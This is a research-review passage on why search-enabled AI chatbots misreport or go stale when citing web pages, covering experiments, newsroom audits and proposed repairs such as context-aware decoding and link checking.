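| Statements in the context | Chose the wrong value |
|---|---|
| True statement about something else | 29.3% |
| False statement | 75.4% |
| Correct statement and true statement about something else | 0.9% |
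| Correct statement and false statement | 21.0% |

In the last row, the models chose the false answer in a fifth of cases even though both their memory and the correct statement supported the right one, so outdated memory cannot explain these errors.

The results also suggest that old pages do more harm when their claims are undated. A page stating that the Alder Museum charged £8 until March 2026 should cause little trouble next to one that gives today's price of £12. A travel blog that gives £8 without a date is more like the false statement, because nothing in it shows that the price is old.

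The models chose the false value in 38.1% of cases when the false statement came first, but in only 3.9% when the correct statement came first. A misleading page at the top of the search results could therefore cause more errors than the same page further down. But the question came before both statements, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the first statement had more influence because it came first or because it was nearest the question. Their test used single sentences and models that answered without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to a chatbot that reads whole pages.

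Another test of small models also found that memory rarely overrides the passage a model is given. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three models given misleading passages repeated the false answer in 59.6% of their 2,350 answers and gave the right answer from memory in 4.3%. The remaining 36.2% were other wrong answers, which fit the writing explanation better than the memory explanation.

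### How much text is enough

The right page can still lack the information needed to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to distinguish this problem from a model's failure to use the information it has. They call a context *sufficient* if it contains enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. The answer does not have to be true, so an old page that gives £8 as the museum's price would count as sufficient.

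They labelled 115 difficult questions and contexts by hand, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient, and tested five models that are now obsolete.

| | Sufficient context: wrong | Sufficient context: declined to answer | Insufficient context: wrong | Insufficient context: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 11% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 2% | 40% | 50% |
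| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 5% | 19% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 3% | 35% | 56% |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, missing information was a major source of wrong answers. GPT-4o gave eight wrong answers both when the context was sufficient and when it wasn't, and the number was no higher without sufficient context mostly because GPT-4o declined to answer when information was missing. Four of the five models gave a wrong answer to at least one question in eight when the context was sufficient. Some of those errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since Joren and colleagues found cases in their larger datasets where the source contradicted the answer listed as correct.

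Incomplete text can also make a model more likely to answer when it should not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions when it had no retrieved text, but only 52% when it had some.

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a system finds more of the missing text, using 1,000 questions that each require several linked facts. One example is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. A system has to identify the publisher, Frederick Douglass, before it can find his wife, but it may instead look up William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, a checklist of the questions it still had to answer, without changing the search tool or the documents.

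Wrong answers where the system had missed a necessary passage fell from 382 to 234, but total wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. (The paper's accuracy figure for the improved system implies a total of 498.) With a different search model, wrong answers with a missed passage fell from 383 to 274, and the total from 577 to 572. More of the remaining errors came from answering too early, reasoning badly or declining to answer.

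Finding the right text seems to mostly replace one kind of error with another, though the way errors were categorized exaggerates the shift. If the system ticked off a checklist item before it had the necessary passage, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error, even though the passage was missing. The original system had no checklist, so the same mistake usually counted as missing evidence. The small fall in total errors is more reliable, and it suggests that better searching alone would not have fixed most of this model's errors.

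Very small models may fail to use a passage even when it contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 such failures by four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. In at least 61% of each model's failures, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Those replies could have been remembered or invented, so this result does not help decide between the memory explanation and the writing explanation.

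Varying the length of each source tests more directly how much text a model needs. Chaganti (2026) did this in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, using a research agent that ran on a laptop with a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent wrote cited reports on 63 research questions, each taken from a recent paper. It used sources it had found by searching in one version and was given the original paper's cited sources in the other. A separate model judged whether each source supported the claim it was cited for.

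| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, sources found by searching | Claims supported, sources from the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Showing the model more of each source increased support in both versions, with most of the increase between 400 and 800 characters. With a second judge, support rose similarly, from 44% to 61% for the sources the agent had found. Onweller and colleagues found that support fell as models searched more, but the two results are compatible because they let the models consult more sources, whereas Chaganti showed the model more of each one.

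At 400 characters, roughly the length of a long snippet, the model may have had to guess at findings that came later in the source, which fits the source-handling explanation. But about 42% of the claims still lacked support at 1,500 characters, and the sources from the original papers did no better at that length than the ones the agent had found. Source handling could still explain some of these unsupported claims, because 1,500 characters is only about the length of an abstract. The longer extracts also reached further into each source, so the gain may have come from seeing the findings rather than from the extra length. Chaganti suggests using extracts from the middle of a document or from random places to separate the two.

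## Whether citations and outside audits can reveal the cause

Researchers who put a page into the prompt know what text the model had. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini a question sees only the answer and its links, and has to infer what text the model had. A link seems to show where a claim came from.

### Supporting a claim and producing it

A cited page can support a claim even if the model didn't use that page to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the page, the page supports the claim, and the page causally influenced the claim. Most citation checks test only whether the page supports the claim.

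In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model has two documents. One says Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document. It may have read the answer there, or it may have known the answer from training and then cited a document that agreed. The reader sees the same sentence and the same link either way. In the second case the link is a *post-rationalised citation*, meaning that the page agrees with the claim but the model did not get the claim from it. If the model cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears in it, the citation is unsupported, and a reader who opens the document can notice this.

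Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to attach, so those pages can't have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which receives the documents before it answers and which Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a short phrase that it had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", added just that phrase to a different passage, and asked again.

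When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from a random document. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

The paper's summary puts the share of unfaithful citations at up to 57%, which goes too far. The passage that originally supported the phrase still seems to have been in the context, so the model could have taken the answer from it and also cited the altered passage. Some of the relevant passages may also have supported the claim before anyone added to them. Still, the experiment suggests that Command R+ chose some citations by matching words. A citation chosen that way is poor evidence of where the claim came from, whether that was memory or another page.

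With a post-rationalised citation, the page does support the claim, so the answer is not a misreport, but it can become one when the facts change. A chatbot that gave the Alder Museum's £8 ticket price from memory and linked to the museum's ticket page would have looked reliable until March 2026. From April, it would have given the old price and linked to a page that contradicts it.

### Changing a value to see which one returns

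*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly whether the page had influenced the claim. It adapted the name-swapping experiments of Longpre and colleagues to answers with citations.

One of their questions asked who played Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. The model's answer dated the film to 1977, which also appeared in the retrieved passages. The researchers used a program to replace 1977 with 1952 in every passage, including the titles, and then asked the question again. If the new answer gave 1952, the model had taken the year from the passages. If it gave 1977, which no longer appeared in any passage, the model had taken the year from memory. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither year and left out questions that themselves contained the value to be replaced.

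In this case the model, Qwen2.5 7B, still wrote 1977 and cited three passages for it. But when altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote 1967.

The table gives the results for six open models, each tested on 800 questions. The last two columns show how often each model attached a citation to the value.

| | Value came from memory | Rate | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
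|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a passage almost every time, whether the value came from memory or from the passages. A reader therefore cannot tell from the presence of a citation which one the model used.

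The largest Qwen models relied on memory more than the smallest, although the 3B and 7B models had the same rate. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so training differences seem to matter at least as much as size.

The 14B model also gave 140 answers that repeated the false value but objected to it, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did. Asked when the last season of the television series *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages but leave them out of the citation figures. Without them, the model's memory rate would be 20%.

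The rates also depend on how far the program moved a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with drug doses. The main results therefore partly measure a sensible refusal to believe an absurd date. The changes of two to five years are closer to a real update, and they give the lowest rates.

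Even those rates describe the model's answers to the altered passages better than its answers to the originals. The original page and the model's memory both gave 1977, so the model may well have copied the year from the page at first and fallen back on memory only when the altered page became hard to believe. A model can also answer from memory at first and then follow the altered page. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original value without any passage for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. When the page and memory agree, a claim may come from both.

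In an early version of the test, answers taken from a source could be counted as memory, because the program changed the text of the passages but not their titles. Under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics", for instance, the text gave the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have read the heading, but the program counted its answer as memory. Correcting this cut the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. An outsider judging a commercial chatbot has the same problem on a larger scale, because any text the outsider doesn't know about will look like memory.

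The test covers only numbers that appear in both the answer and the passages. The models are also older and much smaller than those behind today's assistants. Abbas and colleagues note that the trend within the Qwen family suggests higher rates for larger models, but they tested none above 14 billion parameters. The newer and larger gemma-4-31b accepted no outdated claims when Walters and colleagues put the right page in its prompt, which is a reason for caution.

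### Why the automatic checkers failed

Most researchers who study citations check only whether the cited source supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues, for example, cite a 2023 study by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from the AI search engines of the time. Researchers often automate this check with an *entailment checker*, a model that scores how strongly one text implies another.

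Abbas and colleagues tested whether low support scores from four such checkers would reveal which claims came from memory. Their measure was how often a checker rated a randomly chosen memory claim as less supported than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, with ties counting as half. A perfect checker would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The four checkers averaged 0.53 across the six models.

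The researchers say the cause is structural, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The cited passage therefore supports the claim, and the checker finds nothing wrong.

That explanation does not fit their own experiment. The program had removed the original value from every passage, so a model that repeated it had no agreeing passage to cite. For Qwen2.5 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in 0 of 35 memory claims, compared with 96.5% of the 373 cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have caught all 35 memory claims and wrongly flagged about 13 others. On the same measure, that search would score:

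0.965 + 0.035 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.98

The checker scored 0.53 on the same 408 claims. The comparison is a little unfair, since the search would be given the number to look for, while the checker had to judge a whole sentence. Still, the checker gave the claims from memory, which the passages contradicted, an average support score of 0.33, and the claims from the passages only 0.21, so it was failing at the task it was built for. A weak checker explains this result at least as well as the models' behaviour does.

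For ordinary citations, though, Abbas and colleagues are right that checking whether a page supports a claim cannot reveal where the model got the claim. When the page and the model's memory agree, even a perfect checker would find that the page supports the claim, whichever of them produced it.

They had more success measuring how the model's probabilities for the disputed value changed when they removed the passages. The best version averaged 0.79. But this method mainly detects whether the model could already produce the value without the passages, and a model that could do so can still take the value from the page. Fewer than half of the flags were correct, no matter how few claims the researchers flagged. The method also needs probabilities with and without the retrieved text, which the companies behind the leading chatbots do not provide.

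### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

Audits of chatbots on the market have to rely on the answers and links the chatbots give. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to lead one of the largest, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their sites lifted the blocks. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

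The study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 20% includes misquotations, but the table's accuracy column, which comes from the study's published counts, leaves them out.

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
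| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual ones. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant sourcing issue. It also often wrote "according to RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster) or similar, with no link or a link to a different source. The EBU suspects that Gemini did this because it was asked to use a particular broadcaster.

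The 31% is therefore not the rate at which chatbots misread pages. Without Gemini it would be 18%, which still includes irrelevant and missing links. The study also has a closer measure of misreporting. Among answers that named a participating broadcaster as a source, 15% misrepresented its content through significant inaccuracies. The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they were judging how chatbots treated their own work while calling for regulators to act.

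The BBC had run a similar test on its own content in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the second. The chatbots may have improved, but the second round also had fewer questions about developing stories, which are harder for chatbots. But the BBC had used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which could have hidden part of an improvement.

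When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, so a new round had probably not appeared by then. The companies have since replaced the models the broadcasters tested.

Two audits from 2026 give a more favourable picture, but they measured different things. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They asked 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. The test measured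 whether chatbots reject falsehoods, which they could do even while citing a page that doesn't mention the subject.

The British fact-checker Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The Turkish news service TRT Haber reports in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* that the chatbots were usually right. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Either the search or the model could have caused this variation, as with Bing's changing answers about the candidates in Hesse.

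### Three answers that named the wrong pope

One of the EBU's questions was "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but in late May three of the assistants still named Francis in at least one answer.

Gemini gave no link and advised the user to look for articles about Francis on the site of the Dutch broadcaster NOS. It may not have searched at all, in which case its answer was stale but did not misreport a source.

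ChatGPT, answering in Swedish for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, gave two links, one to Yle's site and one to Wikipedia's article about Yle, which has nothing to do with the question. The search query probably included the request to use Yle's sources. If the search returned nothing useful about the pope, the model may have answered from memory, and the source-handling and memory explanations would both be partly right. But the Yle page could also have contained an older item about Francis.

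Copilot's answer seems the most revealing. It named Francis as the current pope and then said he had died on 21 April 2025, with links to the Dutch Wikipedia article about him. His death was only five weeks earlier, so the model is unlikely to have learned the date in training and had almost certainly received some current text, but all three explanations still fit.

| | How Copilot could have come to name Francis |
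|---|---|
| Memory | The text named Leo XIV as pope, but twelve years of training text about Pope Francis made his name the likelier continuation. |
| Source handling | The text covered Francis's life and death but stopped before it mentioned his successor. |
| Writing | The text named Leo XIV, but the model put the name of the article's subject into the sentence, as it might have done with a pope it had never heard of. |

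The contradiction does suggest some failure in the writing, because the date of death should have kept the model from calling Francis the current pope. But either of the other failures could have come first. The model could have written "Francis" from memory, or because it had no other name, and then continued with facts about him.

Even if the Wikipedia article names Leo XIV in its first paragraph, opening it would not show what caused the error, because Copilot may not have received that text. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics overlooked this possibility when they blamed Bing's chatbot on the grounds that accurate information was available.

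### Errors that leave a trace

Some wrong answers contain better clues to their cause. In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which would be 11%. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events, had enough information to investigate 29 of them, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

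Both of ChatGPT's numbers are in the source, which gives the 25 in the phrase "25 of those 29". If ChatGPT had the 25, it probably had the 29 too, so missing text is an unlikely cause. Outdated memory is also unlikely, since ChatGPT reproduced the source's figures. ChatGPT seems to have made the error while writing its answer, although an earlier component could have made it while summarising the page.

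Full Fact found a similar clue in an answer about how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out where the number came from:

14,526 arrivals up to 1 August − 2,316 arrivals in July = 12,210

The result wrongly includes the arrivals on 1 August. Both starting figures were only days old, so Gemini must have got them from the search rather than from training, and the mistake was in the calculation. But Gemini may have needed to calculate only because the search had not returned the half-year figure, in which case source handling contributed to the error.

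Old links can also help reveal the cause. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. This is a wrong-source answer, and the article's age is enough to explain the error. The model could in principle have produced the claim from memory of the same trial, but the error can be explained without that.

These cases are informative because few processes would produce a wrong answer in such an unusual form. The answer "Francis" is much less informative because the name appeared in the training data, on many old web pages, and in current articles about his death, and any of these could have supplied it.

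### What an audit would need to record

The EBU's broadcasters saved the text of each answer, the addresses of its sources and the position of the links. To find the cause of an error, an auditor would also need records from inside the system.

| Record | What it would show about Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether the system searched, and with what query | Whether the request for NOS sources distorted the search |
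| The results, with their snippets and dates | Whether any result named Leo XIV |
| The exact text that entered the context, after any extraction, filtering or shortening | Whether Leo XIV's name reached the model |
| The system prompt and the output of any earlier component | Whether the model had the right date, and whether a summary introduced the error |
| The model's version and settings | Which model to use when repeating the question |

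If Leo XIV's name was missing from the context, source handling contributed to the error. If the name was there, the auditor could not tell from the log alone whether memory or writing caused the error, because either could produce the same wrong answer from the same text. The auditor would have to run the model again.

An auditor could do this through value substitution, replacing "Francis" with an invented name throughout the recorded text, leaving Leo XIV in place, and asking the question many times. If the model still answered "Francis", the name could only have come from memory. If it named the invented pope, who is dead according to the text, it would be misusing the text, and outdated memory would not be contributing to the error. If it answered "Leo XIV" every time, the original error probably depended on the remembered name and the name on the page reinforcing each other. The invented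 name would have to be plausible, since a model may rightly reject an absurd one.

Only the companies can supply a complete log for ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, which is not the case for the open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied. Outsiders can connect a company's model to their own search tool, as Walters and colleagues did, but the model may then behave differently, as GPT-5.6 Luna did.

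Auditors can improve their evidence without the companies' help by saving a copy of every cited page when they collect the answer. The copy would keep a later change to the page from looking like a chatbot's mistake, though it would not show what the model received. Where the product allows it, auditors can also repeat each question with search turned off to see whether the model gives the same outdated answer without it. If it does not, the model's memory is much less likely to be the cause.

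## What the repairs that work say about the cause

A repair can test an explanation as well as fix an error. If engineers weaken only the influence of a model's memory and the misreports stop, memory probably helped cause them. The same reasoning applies to a better search or a check on the finished text, but few repairs change only one thing.

### Subtracting what the model remembers

The most direct repair for the memory explanation is *context-aware decoding*, which changes how a model picks each token. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, had the model score every candidate twice, once with the page in its context and once without it, and combined the two scores:

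new score = (1 + a) × score with the page − a × score without the page

The number a sets the strength of the repair, and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose a model has the Alder Museum's current ticket page in its context but learned the old price in training. The scores in this example are invented, and a is 0.5.

| | With the page | Without the page | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "£8" (old price) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 |
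| "£12" (new price) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.45 |

Without the repair, "£8" scores higher than "£12", 2.0 to 1.8, even though the page has already lowered the score for "£8" by 1.0 and raised the score for "£12" by 1.3. The repair adds half of each change again, which puts "£12" ahead by 2.45 to 1.5.

The formula strengthens the page's effect whether or not the page is true. Suppose the museum still charges £8 and the page is a spoof that gives £12. The scores could be exactly the same, and the repair would then change the model's answer from "£8", which is correct, to "£12".

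Shi and colleagues tested the method on models that are now obsolete. One of them, Meta's LLaMA, answered "Two" when asked how many football World Cups Argentina had won, although its context listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The table shows how often two models gave exactly the answer in the passage, first for Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names and then for the original passages.

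| | Swapped name: no repair | Swapped name: repaired | Original passage: no repair | Original passage: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6% | 37.7% | 23.8% | 34.0% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0% | 77.1% | 85.5% | 82.5% |

FLAN-T5 was trained to follow instructions, while LLaMA was trained only to continue text. Without any repair, FLAN-T5 already gave the swapped name almost three quarters of the time, so the method had less to correct. Today's assistants are also trained to follow instructions, so LLaMA's large gain is a poor guide to how much the method would help them.

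LLaMA also improved on the original passages, which had not been altered to contradict anything. In a test on news summaries, LLaMA and the other models made fewer unsupported statements with the repair. One summary written without the repair reported the death of an Irish actor and added an age, 82, that the article did not mention. The summary written with the repair left the age out. The model probably added the age because obituaries usually give one, not because it had an outdated memory of the actor. It would tend to write an age even without the page, and the formula lowers the score of anything that is likely without the page. A method designed to counter memory therefore also removes some errors that the writing explanation covers.

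### When the page is wrong

In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the method with correct and false pages. They first asked four open models about each fact without a page to find out which facts each model remembered correctly. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over the four models.

| | Wrong memory, correct page | Right memory, false page | Right memory, correct page |
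|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 82% | 3% | 82% |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 46% | 0.4% | 39% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 83% | 22% | 85% |

Without a repair, the models did equally well with a correct page whether their memory was right or wrong. If memory often outweighed the page, a wrong memory should have lowered their score. The comparison isn't exact, because the two columns cover different facts and many of the wrong memories may have been weak guesses. But these models clearly had more trouble with false pages. All four named Paris as the capital of France without a page but answered "Lyon" when a page said so, even without the repair.

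Context-aware decoding also did badly with correct pages, partly because it made some answers too long and others too short. One model gave the right country and then kept copying the page, while another shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Both answers count as wrong under exact-match scoring.

Jiang and colleagues' method compares how confident the model is in its top choice with and without the page. If the page makes the model more confident, the method strengthens the page's influence. Otherwise, it moves the answer towards the model's memory. This helped when the page was false, but the models still answered correctly only about a fifth of the time. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) also found that choosing either the scores with the page or those without it is usually enough, without combining the two.

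Estimates of how much computation the method needs differ. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) estimates that it needs twice as much as ordinary generation, because the model runs twice. But the second run leaves out the page, as the formula for computation in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) shows. With a page of 2,000 tokens, a question of 50 and an answer of 50, the model processes 2,200 tokens instead of 2,100, about 5% more. A bigger obstacle for outside researchers is that the method needs the model's scores, and many commercial services return only text.

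### Prompts and training

A simpler repair is to tell the model to answer only from the page. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared such a prompt with context-aware decoding on six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They scored how closely the answers matched the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed |
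|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| Both | 69.9 | 71.1 | 1.21 |

The prompt did almost no harm but helped little, so unclear instructions probably caused few of the errors. Context-aware decoding helped more with the altered passages but lowered scores on ordinary ones. In one case it changed a correct answer of "111" to "two".

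Prompts can also make a model rely more on its memory. When Abbas and colleagues put four sample answers in the prompt instead of none, the share of values that came from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%. How much a model relies on memory therefore depends on the prompt as well as on its training.

Developers can also train a model to follow its context. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn facts from Wikidata into 10,000 questions with passages. Some passages gave the answer plainly, some required several steps, some included unrelated material, and some contradicted a well-known fact. They then trained a model on these questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

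In early experiments, a model rewarded only for short answers learned to copy fragments of the passage and lost its ability to write full answers. Si and colleagues therefore added a second reward, which the model earned if it could still find the right short answer when its own full answer replaced the passage.

Si and colleagues report that this training raised the overall score of Llama 3 8B by 22.6% across 11 tests. Only one of the four kinds of passage was designed to contradict the model's existing knowledge, so the gain could come from better reading as well as from less reliance on memory.

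Simpler training had mixed results. On one set of altered passages, ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, raised Llama 3 8B's score from 49% to 65%. But its score fell from 52% to 43% on another test with false passages, and from 31% to 19% on questions with retrieved documents. The model may have learned the format of the first test rather than a general habit of following the page. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) adds that such training takes a lot of computing power and is often hard to transfer to another model.

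Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, aimed more narrowly at memory. They left the model itself unchanged and trained a small control for the MLP block in each layer, the component that earlier research linked to factual recall:

new running total = old running total + α × contribution of the MLP block

The control sets a separate α for each token. A value below 1 weakens the block's contribution, and a value above 1 strengthens it, which could help when the page lacks the answer. The controls add less than 0.01% to the model's parameters. The method beat competing ones by up to 3.49% on standard tests, though that is its best result, not a typical one. This supports the memory explanation better than most training results do, because the repair changes only these blocks, but the blocks do more than recall facts.

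Following the page is not always the right goal. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same text can improve a model's performance on tasks that depend on the page and worsen it on tasks that depend on the model's own knowledge.

### Better searching and reading

The first repair for poor source handling is to make sure the model searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces instructions that researchers extracted from OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model. The instructions require a search for anything that could benefit from current information and include a warning that the model's knowledge is "very likely out of date".

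In the tests by Walters and colleagues, turning on search raised every model's accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search and more than 90% with it. The facts had changed after the training cutoff, so a model without search could at best guess the new values. The gain shows how many stale answers search can prevent, but it does little to explain why a model misreports a page it has found.

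A better query would help when the original one contains the error. In the PayPal case, a query for "PayPal CEO" would have been less likely to favour outdated pages than Luna's query, which named Alex Chriss. A tester could measure the effect by running both queries with everything else unchanged. Finding more of the right text may not be enough, though. The checklist that Wei and colleagues added helped their system find missing passages but barely reduced its wrong answers.

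Ranking results by date could reduce errors even if the model reads no better than before. The models that Wang and colleagues tested chose a false statement more often when it came first, so it might help to put a museum's new ticket page above an old travel blog that lists the previous price. But if the blog's owner had just corrected a spelling mistake, ranking by date would put the old price first.

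Requiring the model to open pages looks promising because Walters and colleagues found fewer stale answers when models had opened a page than when they relied on snippets. But the models chose when to open one. A fairer test would force the model to open a page for a random subset of questions and compare the error rate with the error rate on the rest. The result may also vary by model, since putting the page in the prompt ended the errors for gemma-4-31b but not for qwen3-8b.

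The copy of a page that a model opens can also be out of date. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) asked four AI search services to quote particular words from web pages and compared the replies with fresh downloads. Anthropic's service sometimes answered from an old copy. The researchers could confirm this because Anthropic reports when it fetched each page, but the results for the other three services were inconclusive. Opening more pages may not improve accuracy either, since Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less accurate as models searched more.

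### Quoting first

A system can reduce writing errors by making the model copy the relevant sentence before summarising. In the Gap demonstration, the copied sentence would have put both margins and their labels right next to the place where the model had to choose one. Models sometimes invent quotations too, but a program can check a quotation by searching for it in the page, which is much easier than judging a paraphrase.

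Quoting first would also help identify the cause of an error. If the model quotes the current price and then writes the old one in its answer, it must have received the right text. If it finds nothing to quote, the text may have been missing, although the model could also have overlooked it.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar approach for short answers. The model first answers normally, and a program accepts the answer if its exact words occur in the passage. If they don't, the program removes the passage and gets the model's answer from memory. It then tries up to two replacements, using context-aware decoding and a related method, and rejects any that repeat the answer from memory when the passage favours a different one. For one test question, this replaced 1922, the year from memory, with 1971, the year in the passage.

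The method scored 72.8 on altered passages and 77.0 on ordinary ones, better than any repair in the earlier table, but the models had to process 1.71 times as many tokens. When Lee and colleagues generated the replacements with ordinary prompts instead, about half of the overall gain remained. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking the answer and trying again, which can correct an error whether or not memory caused it.

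The check would not catch a wrong price for the Alder Museum. The museum's ticket page gives both prices with their dates, so the program would find "£8" in the text and accept it.

### Checking links and claims

The simplest check on a citation is whether its web address works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested addresses from ten models and deep research systems of 2024 and 2025. (The paper's summary gives the total as 53,090, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.) If an address failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no saved copy, they counted the address as invented.

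By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their addresses. Between 5% and 18% did not work, including those of real pages that had since disappeared. The rates of invention could be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it would also count as invented, though Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

None of the roughly 110 dead links from four OpenAI models with search had a saved copy. A search engine is unlikely to return so many pages that never existed, so the models probably composed these addresses from patterns learned in training. In OpenAI's deep research system, by contrast, 65% of the dead links had once worked, which suggests that its search index was outdated.

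Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a tool for testing addresses and let them correct their answers to 435 questions.

| | Dead addresses before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. In a sample of these, 11% were dead, so the true rates of dead addresses after correction are probably one or two percentage points higher. How well the repair works also depends on the model. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still did not work.

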